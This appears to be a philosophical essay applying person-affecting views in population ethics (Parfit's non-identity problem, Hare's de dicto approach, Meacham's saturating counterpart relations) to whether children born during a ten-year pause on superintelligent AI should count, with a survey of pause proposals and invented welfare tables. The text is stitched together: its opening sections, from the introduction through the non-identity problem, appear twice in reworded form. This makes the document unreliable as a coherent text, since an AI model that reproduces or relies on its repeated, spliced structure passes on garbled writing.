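# Wide person-affecting views and the children born during a pause on frontier AI

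## Why future children are hard to count when deciding the pace of AI

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. On person-affecting views, which are one family of positions in this field, what matters is how people fare, and adding happy people is not in itself required. Philosophers have mostly debated these views using examples about parents and climate policy, but they also bear on how fast to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Suppose a government can allow such a system to be used now or hold it back for ten years while researchers try to make it safer. More than a billion children will be born in those ten years. Should the government count them, and if so, are they a reason to wait or to go ahead?

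Children born during a pause on frontier AI could gain or lose from it. A launch (the moment when superintelligent AI goes into use) could kill everyone if it goes wrong, and if ten years of work during a pause would lower that risk, these children stand to gain as much as anybody. But a launch that goes well could bring cures and much longer lives. A child born in the second year of the pause has to wait eight years for those, and may die in the meantime of something the new medicine would have cured. If the government instead launches at once and everyone dies, most of these children never exist, and it is unclear whether someone who never exists can be a victim of the launch.

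### Neutrality about happy people

The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson gave person-affecting views their slogan in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." It reflects the ordinary thought that a couple who could have a happy child are free to have one or not. If they decide against it, they have not wronged anyone, because no child exists to miss out.

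That is easy to accept about one couple but harder about everyone. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Derek Parfit (2017) imagined that people discover how to live for a thousand years by a method that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. If an outcome can only be worse by being worse for someone, this outcome is no worse than if people had kept having children. Parfit thought that conclusion deeply mistaken, given what later generations might have achieved, though he granted that it is not obviously mistaken.

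Parfit also pointed out a gap in the slogan. Hardly anyone is neutral about creating a child whose whole life would be suffering. But if coming into existence with a wretched life can be bad for a person, even though never existing would not have been better for them, then by the same reasoning coming into existence with a happy life should be able to be good for a person. Parfit would concede at most that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them, a difference of degree that falls well short of neutrality.

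Someone who likes the slogan still has to say which people to make happy. The positions in the table differ on the decade cohort, meaning all the children born, or due to be born, in the ten years after the decision.

| View | Whose welfare matters | What follows for the decade cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Everyone who ever lives, added up | Every child counts in full, and so do all the generations after them |
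| Presentist | Existing people, meaning those alive when the government decides | None of the children count |
| Necessitarian | People who will exist whichever option the government takes | Only children who would be born under every option count |
| Narrow | The same individual, compared across options | A child counts only in a comparison between options under which that very child is born |
| Wide | The same individual, and also different individuals who fill the same role | The children of one policy can stand in comparison with the different children of another |

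A role here is a description that different people could satisfy, such as "the first child born in Lagos in 2030".

The total view is the only position in the table that is not person-affecting. On this view, the decade cohort adds little, since a billion children are few compared with all the people who might live over the next million years. The cohort matters far more to someone who has excluded those later generations and is asking whether the children of the 2030s must also be excluded.

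Necessitarian and narrow views largely agree when there are two options, but they differ when there are three. Suppose the government can launch now, pause for five years or pause for ten, and the two pauses are identical until year five. A girl born in year three exists under either pause but not under an immediate launch. A necessitarian ignores her in every comparison. On a narrow view, she counts when the two pauses are compared with each other, but not when either is compared with launching now.

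### The non-identity problem

The case for looking beyond narrow person-affecting views comes from a puzzle Parfit named the non-identity problem. His best-known example, from the 1980s, is a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start that affects him all his life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start.

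Having a baby now would not be worse for the girl's child, although most people want to tell her that it would. If she had waited, her son would not have existed, so no better life was ever open to him, and the life he has is worth living. In his last paper, Parfit traced the mistake to the phrase "her child", which sounds like the name of one particular person but, in the vocabulary of wide views, refers to a role filled by whichever child she has.

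That paper gives a cleaner version in three cases. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she takes a painless treatment, the child she is carrying will die at forty instead of eighty. Refusing would clearly be wrong, and any narrow view can explain why, since refusing is much worse for that child. Sarah is not pregnant, and any child she could ever conceive would die at forty after a good life. Most people think she may have a child. Clare can conceive now and have a child who will die at forty, or wait two months and have a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she ought to wait.

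Some philosophers have argued that Clare is wrong not to wait because she violates her child's rights, or harms him in some way without making him worse off. Sarah's case is meant to rule out these explanations. Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, and Sarah does nothing wrong. The only difference between them is that Clare could easily have had another child who would have lived twice as long. So if Clare's choice is wrong, it must be because of a fact about somebody who never exists.

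Not everyone accepts that it is wrong. The philosopher David Boonin, whose 2014 book Parfit discusses at length, keeps the principle that an act which is worse for no one cannot be wrong, and he accepts its implications. To make them easier to accept, he points out that a rich person who fails to send a small sum that would save a distant child's life has let things go much worse, yet many people would not call the failure wrong. Parfit replied that this comparison brings in a question about how much people must sacrifice. If the better choice requires no sacrifice from anyone and violates no one's rights, it is very hard to see why the worse choice should be permissible. On a middle position, which Parfit called a Two-Tier View, people have reasons to avoid such results, but weaker ones than if the results were worse for somebody in particular.

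I find it hard not to side with Parfit in Clare's case, and most readers seem to find it hard too. Boonin conceded that his position is more troubling when the stakes are higher. In Parfit's large-scale example, a community picks a cheap energy policy that heats the planet, and the resulting floods and heat waves kill many people centuries later. The policy also affects who is born, and none of the people it kills would have existed without it. On a strong narrow view, the policy was therefore worse for none of them, and choosing it was not wrong.

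## Why future children are hard to count when deciding the pace of AI

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. Some philosophers in this field hold person-affecting views, on which what matters is how people fare, and adding happy people is not in itself required. Philosophers have mostly debated these views using examples about parents and climate policy, but these views also bear on how fast to build superintelligent AI, which would be substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Suppose a government can either allow such a system to be used now or hold it back for ten years while researchers try to make it safer. More than a billion children will be born in those ten years. Should the government take them into account, and if so, are they a reason to wait or to go ahead?

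Children born during a pause could gain or lose from it. A launch (the moment when superintelligent AI goes into use) could kill everyone, and if ten years of work would lower that risk, these children stand to gain from the work as much as anybody does. But a launch that goes well could bring cures and much longer lives. A child born in the second year of a ten-year pause has to wait eight years or more for those, and she may die in the meantime of something the new medicine would have cured. If the government instead launches at once and everyone dies, most of these children never come into existence. It is not clear whether that makes them victims of the launch, or whether there is nobody to be a victim.

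### Neutrality about happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson gave person-affecting views their slogan in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." It reflects the ordinary intuition that a couple may choose whether to have a happy child. If they decide not to, they have wronged no one, because no child exists to miss out.

The view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone is easy to accept when applied to one couple, but harder when applied to everyone at once. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Derek Parfit (2017) imagined that people could live for a thousand years by a method that left them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. On this view, nothing has gone wrong. Parfit thought that conclusion was deeply mistaken, given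 what later generations might have achieved, though he granted that it was not obviously mistaken.

Parfit also objected that the slogan overlooks miserable lives. Hardly anyone is neutral about creating a child whose whole life would be suffering. Yet if coming into existence with a wretched life can be bad for a person, even though never existing would not have been better for them, then by the same reasoning coming into existence with a happy life can be good for a person. Parfit would concede at most that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them, a difference of degree that falls well short of neutrality.

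Even someone who likes the slogan has to say which people to make happy. The positions in the table differ on whether these people include the decade cohort, meaning all the children born, or due to be born, in the ten years after the decision.

| View | Whose welfare matters | What follows for the decade cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Everyone who ever lives, added up | Every child counts in full, and so do all the generations after them |
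| Presentist | Existing people, meaning those alive when the government decides | None of the children count |
| Necessitarian | People who will exist whichever option the government takes | Only children who would be born under every option count |
| Narrow | The same individual, compared across options | A child counts only in a comparison between options under which that very child is born |
| Wide | The same individual, and also different individuals who fill the same role | The children of one policy can stand in comparison with the different children of another |

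A role here is a description that different people could satisfy, such as "the first child born in Lagos in 2030".

The total view is the only position in the table that is not person-affecting. For someone who holds it, the decade cohort matters little, because a billion children are few compared with all the people who might live over the next million years. The cohort matters far more to someone who has set those later generations aside and is asking whether the children of the next decade must be set aside too.

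Necessitarian and narrow views are nearly equivalent when there are two options, but they differ when there are three. Suppose the government can launch now, pause for five years or pause for ten, and the two pauses are identical until year five. A girl born in year three exists under either pause but not under an immediate launch. A necessitarian ignores her throughout, because she doesn't exist under all three options. On a narrow view, she counts when the two pauses are compared with each other, but not when either is compared with launching now.

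### The non-identity problem

The case for looking past narrow views comes from what Parfit called the non-identity problem. In his best-known example, from the 1980s, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start that affects him all his life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start.

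The son the girl would have now could not get a better start if she waited, because he would never exist. So having a baby now would not be worse for any child, though most people want to tell her that it would be worse for her child. In his last paper, Parfit traced this mistake to the phrase "her child", which sounds like the name of one particular person but covers whichever child she has. In the vocabulary of wide views, the phrase picks out a role.

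That paper presents the problem through three cases. Ruth is pregnant, and her child will die at forty instead of eighty unless she takes a painless treatment. Refusing would plainly be wrong, and any narrow view can explain why, since it would be much worse for that child. Sarah is not pregnant, and any child she could conceive would die at forty after a good life. Most people think she may have a child anyway. Clare can conceive now and have a child who will die at forty, or wait two months and have a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait.

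Sarah's case is meant to rule out some philosophers' view that Clare's refusal to wait is wrong because it violates her child's rights, or harms him without making him worse off. Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, and Sarah does nothing wrong. The only difference is that Clare could easily have had another child who would have lived twice as long. So if Clare's choice is wrong, it must be because of a fact about somebody who never exists.

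The philosopher David Boonin, whose 2014 book Parfit discusses at length, denies that it is wrong. He holds that an act which is worse for no one cannot be wrong, and he accepts what follows from this principle. To make these results seem less troubling, he points out that a rich person who fails to send a small sum that would save a distant child's life has let things go much worse, yet many people would not call the failure wrong. Parfit replied that this comparison raises a separate question about how much people must sacrifice. If the better choice required no sacrifice and violated no one's rights, it would be very hard to see why the worse choice should be permissible. On a middle position, which Parfit called a Two-Tier View, people do have reasons to avoid such results, but weaker ones than if the results were worse for particular people.

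Parfit seems to have the stronger argument when the sacrifice is a two-month wait, and Boonin conceded that his own position is more troubling when the stakes are higher. In Parfit's large-scale example, a community picks a cheap energy policy that heats the planet, causing floods and heat waves that kill many people centuries later. The policy also affects who is born, and none of the people killed would have existed without it. On a strong narrow view, the policy was therefore worse for none of them, and the community did nothing wrong in choosing it.

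### How a decision about AI changes who is born

The energy example spans centuries, but a decision about superintelligence would change which children are born within months. A child grows from one egg and one of many millions of sperm, and if the parents conceive an hour later, the sperm is almost certainly a different one. Parfit inferred that most people would never have existed if their parents' lives had gone even slightly differently before they were conceived.

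News that superintelligence will, or will not, go ahead this year would make share prices jump, lead firms to hire or lay people off, and cause some couples to stay up late arguing or bring a wedding forward. A successful launch would disturb daily life far more than the news. These disturbances spread from household to household and do not die away. A couple in a village with no internet connection might conceive the same child under either policy soon after the decision, but would be very unlikely to do so ten years later.

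The children who will exist whichever policy the government chooses are mainly those already in the womb when it decides. They account for about nine of the decade's 120 months of births, or 7.5 per cent of the children born that decade. Necessitarians and people with a narrow view can both count them. Nearly all the other children would exist under only one policy, so both groups leave them out when comparing launching now with pausing.

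Yet the cohort will be about the same size with or without a pause. Prosperity or a slump might change the birth rate somewhat, but more than a billion children will be born either way, as long as no catastrophe comes first. A ministry planning school places for 2035 needs to know how many six-year-olds to expect, but not who they will be. So it seems odd to leave a billion children out of a decision because nobody can say which billion. A defender of a narrow view will answer that a moral complaint, unlike a school place, needs a particular person to make it. That reply has force, but it also excuses Clare, and anyone who finds it unconvincing in her case has a reason to try a wide view here.

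Unlike in Clare's case, a government choosing the pace of AI does not know in advance whether its choice will greatly change the number of people who ever exist. Parfit sorted choices by whether the same number of people would exist either way, and he thought the hardest questions arise when the number differs. He set many such differences aside because nobody can predict whether an ordinary act will raise or lower the number of future people. If AI would go well whether launched now or in ten years, the choice is roughly a same-number case, because existing people appear in both outcomes, with similar numbers of different children. If an immediate launch would kill everyone, it would predictably lead to far fewer people than a delay.

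### What a pause means, and where proposals stand

A pause here means deliberately and temporarily delaying launch to make it safer, while existing AI stays in use. A permanent ban is a different proposal because it gives up the benefits of a successful launch.

One of the most detailed plans for a long pause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit the largest training runs and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, potentially for decades. They estimated that a pause would gain around six months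 if the United States stopped alone, and perhaps a couple of years if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt on anyone else, so a ten-year pause would have to be close to worldwide.

In the US Congress, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI systems until federal safety rules exist. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in September, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that it is unlikely to pass. A newer discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, has one Republican backer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as the first bill to address the pace of development directly. Under the draft, a federal body could require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures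 would take effect after 18 months.

AI companies have become slightly more open to a pause. In late November, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, argued for a slower pace but called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). On 6 December he wrote that he would support a global, verifiable pause that included China, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He rated the chances of such a pause as very low, especially one that lasted long.

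What the children born during a pause gain or lose from it depends on how long it delays launch, and a measure's official length can be a poor guide to that delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an international deal, because he thinks getting the risk very low will take many years. He also estimated the effects of milder measures, using a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he writes for. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues, as Anthropic has done, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days in that model, a figure he suspects is slightly low. Amodei favours a rule that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new AI model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that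 this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

### From a wide view to the length of a pause

Applying a wide view to that delay first requires a matching rule, which pairs the children born under one policy with those born under another. Caspar Hare, Christopher Meacham and Parfit each worked out a way of making such comparisons. It also requires a rule for roles that nobody fills because an early catastrophe prevents a child from being born. The next step is to estimate how many children a pause of a given length covers, what each of them loses by waiting for the benefits of a launch, and how much danger they face from the launch and from everything else that could kill them before the launch. Those estimates can be used to add the children to a model of the best launch date, such as the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom built for existing people. Because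 children born during a pause become existing people themselves, the government may have to answer to a different group of people by year five and make the decision again.

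## Matching the children of one policy with the children of another

A government choosing between launching superintelligence now and pausing for ten years is also choosing which of two groups of children will be born. Each group has more than a billion children, and very few belong to both. To say that children fare worse under one policy, someone with a wide view has to decide which child in one group to compare with which child in the other, or explain why no pairing is necessary. The answer affects whether the view stays neutral about adding happy people. Parfit's version gives up this neutrality, while Meacham's tries to keep it.

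### Her child, whoever that is

In "Voices From Another World" (2007), the MIT philosopher Caspar Hare applied to this problem an old distinction between claims *de re*, about a particular thing, and claims *de dicto*, about whatever fits a description. "Next year the mayor will be taller" could mean that the present mayor is still growing (de re) or that the city is about to elect somebody taller (de dicto). If Clare waits two months to have a child who lives longer, she makes things de dicto better for her child, because whoever is her child will live longer, but she makes things de re better for no child. Hare says that we should sometimes ask how life would have gone for whoever would have taken your place, even if that person never exists.

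To show that a description can matter morally, Hare imagined Tess, a state safety officer whose tough seat-belt rules make road injuries less severe. *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem* (Räsänen, 2023) retells the case and includes a complaint against her. Collisions depend on split seconds. If Tess had banned seat belts, most of last year's victims would not have spent five seconds fastening them and would have missed the collision. So she made things worse for most of the people who got hurt. Yet she plainly did her job well, because her job was to look after accident victims, whoever they turned out to be.

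Tess's case may prove less than it seems to, because all of her drivers exist whatever she does. One could defend her by adding up gains and losses driver by driver, without mentioning a description, but nobody can do that for children who exist under only one policy.

David Boonin, who denies that Clare does anything wrong, objects on different grounds. He says Tess's job is to make injuries less severe, and she would be doing it badly if she merely steered accidents toward healthier people. Clare's waiting looks more like steering accidents. He also imagines a newly licensed doctor with twice as many applicants as places for patients. If she should do what is best for "my patients", whoever they are, she should take the healthiest applicants and turn the sick away, which is absurd.

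Räsänen answers that the doctor is handing out benefits, whereas having a child is closer to protecting someone from harm, where it is right to look at how the victims end up. In his example, a water inspector must send infected water either to a rich district, where its victims would drop from 100 to 90 on a health scale, or to a poor one, where they would drop from 80 to 75. He would send it to the rich district, although the drop is bigger there. But curing a sick patient also looks like protecting someone from harm. A simpler answer is that the applicants the doctor turns away still exist and are still sick, whereas Clare leaves nobody untreated by waiting. A wide view counts the applicants' loss because it compares individuals with themselves as well as with others in the same role.

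Boonin's doctor example, however, points to a danger in using roles for a whole cohort. Suppose a policy moved births from poor countries to rich ones. "The children of the 2030s" would be better off on average, even though the policy had not improved life in any country. A narrower description, such as "the first child born in Lagos in 2030", makes us less likely to mistake such a shift for an improvement in living conditions.

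### Existence as a benefit

Parfit avoided the pairing problem by claiming that coming to exist with a life worth living benefits a person. He called this an existential benefit. The usual objection is that a benefit has to leave someone better off than they would otherwise have been, and nobody is worse off for never existing. He replied that most benefits are good in themselves. Having friends is better than having none, but the comparison is not what makes friendship good. He also pointed to killing. Being dead is not a way of being badly off, but killing still harms the victim because the rest of their life would have been good.

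He then compared two principles. On the Weak Narrow Principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it would be worse for people. On the Wide Principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it would be less good for people, meaning that it would benefit the people in it less than the other outcome would benefit the people in that one. The words "in one way" leave room for other considerations. The principles agree when the same people exist in both outcomes, but otherwise the narrow one can rank outcomes in a cycle, as in this example, where the numbers are ages at death.

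| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | Never exists |
| B | 80 | Never exists | 60 |
| C | Never exists | 60 | 80 |

Only Tom exists in both A and B, and he does better in B, so on the narrow principle A is worse than B. For the same reason, B is worse than C because of Harry, and C is worse than A because of Dick, so every outcome is worse than one of the others. The Two-Tier View, which gives less weight to existential benefits than to ordinary ones, produces the same circular ranking. On the Wide Principle the three outcomes are equally good, since each gives one person eighty years and another sixty. That seems right, and Parfit reached this answer without matching the people in one outcome with the people in another.

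This approach has an unwelcome consequence for anyone attracted to neutrality. If Dick's first forty years are as good for him as forty extra years would be for Tom, there is no reason to leave them out when adding up how much an outcome benefits people. Adding up everyone's benefits, existential ones included, gives the same figure as adding up everyone's well-being. One version of the Wide Principle, the Wide Collective Principle, says that an outcome is in one way better if it gives people a greater sum of benefits. Parfit recognised that this restates the total view in person-affecting terms. Like the total view, it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

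To resist this, he added a Wide Individual Principle, on which an outcome is in one way better if it benefits each person more, and called the combination the Wide Dual Principle. He compared a million people at a well-being of 1,000 with a hundred billion people at a well-being of 1. The larger population has a hundred times the total well-being, but each member benefits only a thousandth as much, and he thought the difference in benefit per person could plausibly count for more. Still, if everyone in two outcomes is at 100, the Wide Dual Principle implies that the outcome with twice as many people is better.

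Parfit's principle would count the decade cohort, but it would also count everyone who might live afterwards. In the same paper, he wrote that it would be wrong to increase or ignore risks to humanity's survival, because survival would be so good for so many future people. A reader who wants to count a billion children but stay neutral about later generations will need a different principle.

### Harm and counterparts

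Christopher Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* (2012), offers a view that keeps the neutrality but still implies that the fourteen-year-old girl's decision to have a child now is wrong. He assumes that the agent knows exactly what each option would lead to, and that a number can represent how well a whole life goes, positive if the life is worth living and negative if it isn't.

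A person's peak well-being is the highest level they reach in any outcome the agent could bring about. For the purpose of finding the peak, an outcome in which the person doesn't exist counts as zero. The harm an option does is the sum, over everyone who exists in its outcome, of how far each person falls below their peak:

harm of an option = sum of (peak well-being − actual well-being) over the people in its outcome

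On the Harm Minimizing View, an option is permissible if and only if no other option does less harm. Suppose one option leaves two people at +10 each, and another leaves the first person at +15 and the second at 0. The equal option leaves the first person 5 below her best outcome, and the unequal option leaves the second person 10 below his, so only the equal option is permissible.

On this view, people who never exist cannot be harmed, so failing to create a happy person harms nobody, while creating a miserable person harms that person. If an agent can create either nobody or two people, one at +5 and one at −5, then creating them puts the happy person at her peak but leaves the unhappy one 5 below his peak of zero. The agent should therefore create nobody. Parfit rejected this asymmetry between miserable and happy lives, but Meacham finds it intuitive.

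By itself, the Harm Minimizing View has nothing to say against the fourteen-year-old girl. If her child now would be at +5 and a different child later would be at +10, each is at a peak, because neither exists in the other outcome. Meacham therefore changes who counts as the same person for the comparison. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's counterpart theory, on which "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if somebody sufficiently like Bob in another possible world is a plumber. What counts as sufficiently like varies with the conversation, and Meacham doesn't want right and wrong to vary with it too. So he lays down fixed conditions for moral purposes. They apply to each ordered pair of outcomes, where t is the time of the decision:

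1. **One-to-one function.** Nobody in the first outcome has more than one counterpart in the second, and no two people share a counterpart.
2. **Before-t match.** Anyone who exists before t has a counterpart who also exists before t and is indistinguishable from them up to that time. In practice, existing people are their own counterparts.
3. **Saturation.** As many people as possible in the first outcome have counterparts in the second.
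4. **Minimization.** No other pairing that meets the first three conditions would give the first outcome less harm.

Meacham calls a relation that satisfies all four a saturating counterpart relation. The before-t condition makes the girl her own counterpart, and saturation then makes her two possible children counterparts of each other. The child she would have now is 5 below a peak of +10, while the later child is at that peak, so she ought to wait.

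The minimization condition matters when the numbers of people differ. In one of Meacham's examples, with names added here for readability, one outcome contains Ann at +10, and another contains Bea at +10 and Cal at +5. None of them exists yet. In the first outcome, Ann is at her peak whether her counterpart is Bea or Cal. In the second, only one of the two people can have Ann as a counterpart. If it is Cal, he is 5 below his peak and the option does 5 units of harm. If it is Bea, she is at her peak of +10, and Cal, who has no counterpart, is at his own peak of +5, so the option does no harm. Minimization requires the pairing with Bea, so both options are permissible. Without that condition, adding Cal could be wrong merely because he was paired with someone better off.

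Saturation also lets Meacham avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If the choice is between creating ten people at +100 and creating a vast crowd at +1, ten members of the crowd have counterparts at +100. Each of those members is 99 below their counterpart, so creating the crowd does 990 units of harm, however large the crowd is, while creating the ten people at +100 does none.

### Two AI policies with equal births

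Suppose that a launch is certain to go well whether it happens now or in ten years, and that the same number of children will be born either way. For simplicity, let the world contain two adults, Ada and Ben, and three children. The adults would do slightly better with a pause, perhaps because they would have time to retrain before AI takes over their work. The children would do worse because each has a delay loss, which is what a person loses when the benefits of a successful launch come later. Children born earlier in the pause wait longer for those benefits. The numbers in the table are invented.

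| Person or role | Well-being if launched now | Well-being after a pause | Harm from launching now | Harm from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 60 | 64 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 60 | 64 | 4 | 0 |
| First child | 100 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Second child | 100 | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Third child | 100 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 420 | 412 | 8 | 16 |

If the children of the two policies are not counterparts, every child is at their peak welfare, and the last three rows add no harm. Launching now does 8 units of harm to Ada and Ben and pausing does none, so the government must pause. If the children are matched by Meacham's counterpart relation, their losses from the delay count as 16 units of harm, so the government must launch.

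Pairing the children differently would not change this verdict. With two options and equal numbers of people, each pair adds the gap between its members to the harm of whichever option is worse for that pair. The harm of pausing minus the harm of launching therefore always equals total well-being after a launch minus total well-being after a pause. Here both differences are 8. So in a choice like this, with no risk of catastrophe, Meacham's view agrees with the total view and with Parfit's Wide Collective Principle. Anyone who accepts one of these views has to treat delay as bad for the cohort. The three views can disagree once the numbers of people differ or the government has a third option.

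### Objections to matching by role

The matching may seem ad hoc, since someone who began with the right answer about the fourteen-year-old girl and worked backwards might well end up with Meacham's conditions. Meacham says openly that he wants a matching rule to be stable across contexts, to fit ordinary judgments about who is who, and to yield plausible verdicts when combined with the correct moral theory. He admits that looking for the theory and the rule at the same time is delicate, and he advises judging them as a package. He also suggests that people already try to pair up as many individuals as they can when they compare outcomes, which would explain why it is so natural to say that waiting would be better for "her child".

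That explanation supports saturation fairly well but minimization less well. Parents might compare the child they have with the child they would have had a year later, but hardly anyone compares children by how happy they turn out. Meacham grants that further matching conditions, applied before minimization, could fit ordinary judgments better, but he expects they would not change the verdict in most cases.

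To study the children of one decade, an analyst has to require that counterparts be born at about the same time, because Meacham's rule ignores dates of birth. In one of his examples, he pairs people who all live at the same time in one world with people who live alone, one after another, in the other. Under his rule, the counterpart of a girl born in 2031 under a pause could be a man born in 2300 after an early launch.

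A deeper complaint is that a view which compares strangers is no longer about persons. Räsänen notes that Parfit rejected a somewhat similar solution in two earlier books. Parfit thought the phrase "her child" picks out what he called a general person, which is a large group of possible people, one of whom will be actual, rather than a person. Weinberg (2012), in *Existence*, raises a related worry about Hare's appeal to people who never exist. We care about people who exist, and uncontroversially about those who will exist, but it is much less clear that we should care about those who merely might have. Meacham allows that his view might be only "person-affecting-ish" and calls the complaint reasonable, but he thinks a view that solves the problems is interesting whatever its name.

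The complaint matters because one attraction of person-affecting views is that they can explain a wrong by what happens to somebody. Harrington (2022), in *Assessing the Person-Affecting Approach to the Non-Identity Problem*, gives this as a reason to keep looking for a person-affecting solution. When a mother knowingly conceives a child with serious health problems instead of waiting, most people believe she wrongs that child, and an appeal to total well-being doesn't explain how.

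A different reply is that the same children could be born under either policy. Wolf, in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, argues that philosophers have worked with too narrow an idea of identity. On his coarser account, the same child could be born with a genetic impairment or healthy, so the non-identity problem does not arise. This account might work for a couple who conceive a month later than planned, but it is difficult to apply to a policy that changes who marries whom, since the first child born in Lagos in 2030 might then have different parents and a different home.

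Hare's later paper "The Ethics of Morphing" (2009) suggests a way to cover such cases. It argues that wanting things to go better for particular people already commits us to weighing different people against each other. Take a girl born under a pause and a better-off boy born after an immediate launch. Imagine a long series of possible children between them, each slightly better off than the last and differing from it only by a tiny change in genes or circumstances. If such a change doesn't turn one person into another, each step is better for someone, and a benevolent onlooker who cares only about particular people should prefer it. If preferences carry over from step to step, the onlooker should also prefer that the boy exist with his better life than that the girl exist with hers.

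Some philosophers will deny that identity can hold at each step but fail over the whole series, and others will reject the assumption about preferences. But the argument answers the complaint on its own terms. However, it needs a person at both ends of the series, so we cannot use it to compare the girl with nobody.

The minimization condition may also seem biased, because it chooses the pairing that makes each option look least harmful. As the arithmetic for Ada, Ben and the children shows, this choice cannot affect the verdict when there are two options with equal numbers of people. It can matter when there are more options, and the view then has some strange results. In a case that Meacham discusses, an agent can create nobody, two people at +5 and +10, or two other people at +6 and +9. Either couple would be permissible if the only alternative were creating nobody. With all three options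 available, the person at +5 has a counterpart at +6, and the person at +9 has a counterpart at +10. Each couple now contains one unit of harm, so the agent is obliged to create nobody.

Meacham attributes the problem to people applying their verdicts about two options to a choice among three, and he shows that doing this generally leads to a contradiction. Suppose the three outcomes are ten people at +10, ten people at +10 with ten more at +5, and twenty people at +9. It seems permissible to add the people at +5. If there will be twenty people either way, it seems better for all of them to be at +9. But ten people at +10 seems better than twenty at +9. If all these verdicts still held in the three-way choice, no option would be permissible. On Meacham's view, each verdict holds for its own pair of options, and in the three-way choice only the outcome with ten people at +10 is permissible.

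This is a good argument that anyone who shares all three judgments must let the verdict depend on which other options are available. It does less to make the earlier result acceptable, in which having two slightly different ways to share out fifteen units of well-being leaves an agent obliged to create nobody. That result is relevant to actual policy, since a government can usually choose among many lengths of pause, and some children do best under one and some under another. The government can also revise its choice later, which raises further problems for views whose verdicts depend on the available options.

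### How governments already count future people

Outside philosophy, officials routinely compare different people in the same role. Räsänen cites a 2008 British law that prohibits implanting an embryo known to have a disability if another without one is available. A child born from the second embryo could not have been born from the first, so the law does not spare that child a disability. The law makes sense if legislators were comparing the different children the couple might have, though they may have had other reasons.

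Cost-benefit analysis does the same on a larger scale. In Circular A-4, its 2003 guidance for regulators, the US Office of Management and Budget told agencies that society must give some consideration to the interests of future citizens, who cannot take part in today's choices. The guidance does not limit this to citizens who would exist whichever rule an agency chose. Suppose an agency is considering a limit on exhaust fumes that would reduce childhood asthma fifteen years from now. An analyst would estimate how many ten-year-olds there will be then and multiply that number by the fall in each child's risk. None of those children exists yet, and the limit will affect which children are conceived by changing traffic and commutes, but the analyst doesn't need to know which children they will be to make the estimate.

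This practice doesn't prove that wide views are right, since officials may have overlooked the non-identity problem or found it convenient to ignore. But anyone who would leave the decade cohort out of a decision about AI is asking for an exception to how governments treat clean air and safe roads, and should justify it. The practice is also limited because analysts usually apply one population forecast to every option. That simplification is reasonable for policies on exhaust fumes, but not when one option might lead to human extinction and leave most of the forecast children unborn.

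## How to count a child whom an early catastrophe prevents from being born

The number of children born over the next decade will be about the same under every AI policy only if no catastrophe comes first. A launch that kills everyone in ten years would kill more than a billion children born in the meantime, whereas one that kills everyone today would leave nearly all of those children's roles unfilled. Anyone with a wide view therefore has to decide how to compare a person to a role that nobody fills.

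Meacham's view does not settle this, because he assumes that agents know exactly what each option would lead to. He mentions only in passing that one could account for uncertainty by measuring harm in terms of a person's expected well-being, the probability-weighted average of the levels they might have. Thornley says in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that how to extend such views to risky choices is an open question. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, offers a detailed answer and argues that the obvious extensions go wrong. The asymmetry is the view that we ought not to create miserable people but need not create happy ones.

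### A child due in year five

In this example, a child is due halfway through a ten-year pause. Launching now has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and safety research lowers this risk by a tenth each year. After ten years it is 20 per cent × 0.9¹⁰, or just under 7 per cent. A successful launch gives the child 1,400 years of life, assuming a cure for ageing. If a launch after ten years fails, she dies at five. For simplicity, every year of life is equally good, and nothing else can kill her before the launch.

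We also need to know how early and late failures are related. Suppose that ten years of research can only help, so that a late launch fails only if an early one would have failed too. There are then three possible states of the world, which differ in something the government can neither see nor change, such as how hard it is to make superintelligence safe.

| State of the world | Probability | Child's life if launched now | Child's life after a pause |
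|---|---|---|---|
| Both launches would succeed | 80% | 1,400 years | 1,400 years |
| Only the early launch would fail | 13% | Never born | 1,400 years |
| Both launches would fail | 7% | Never born | 5 years |

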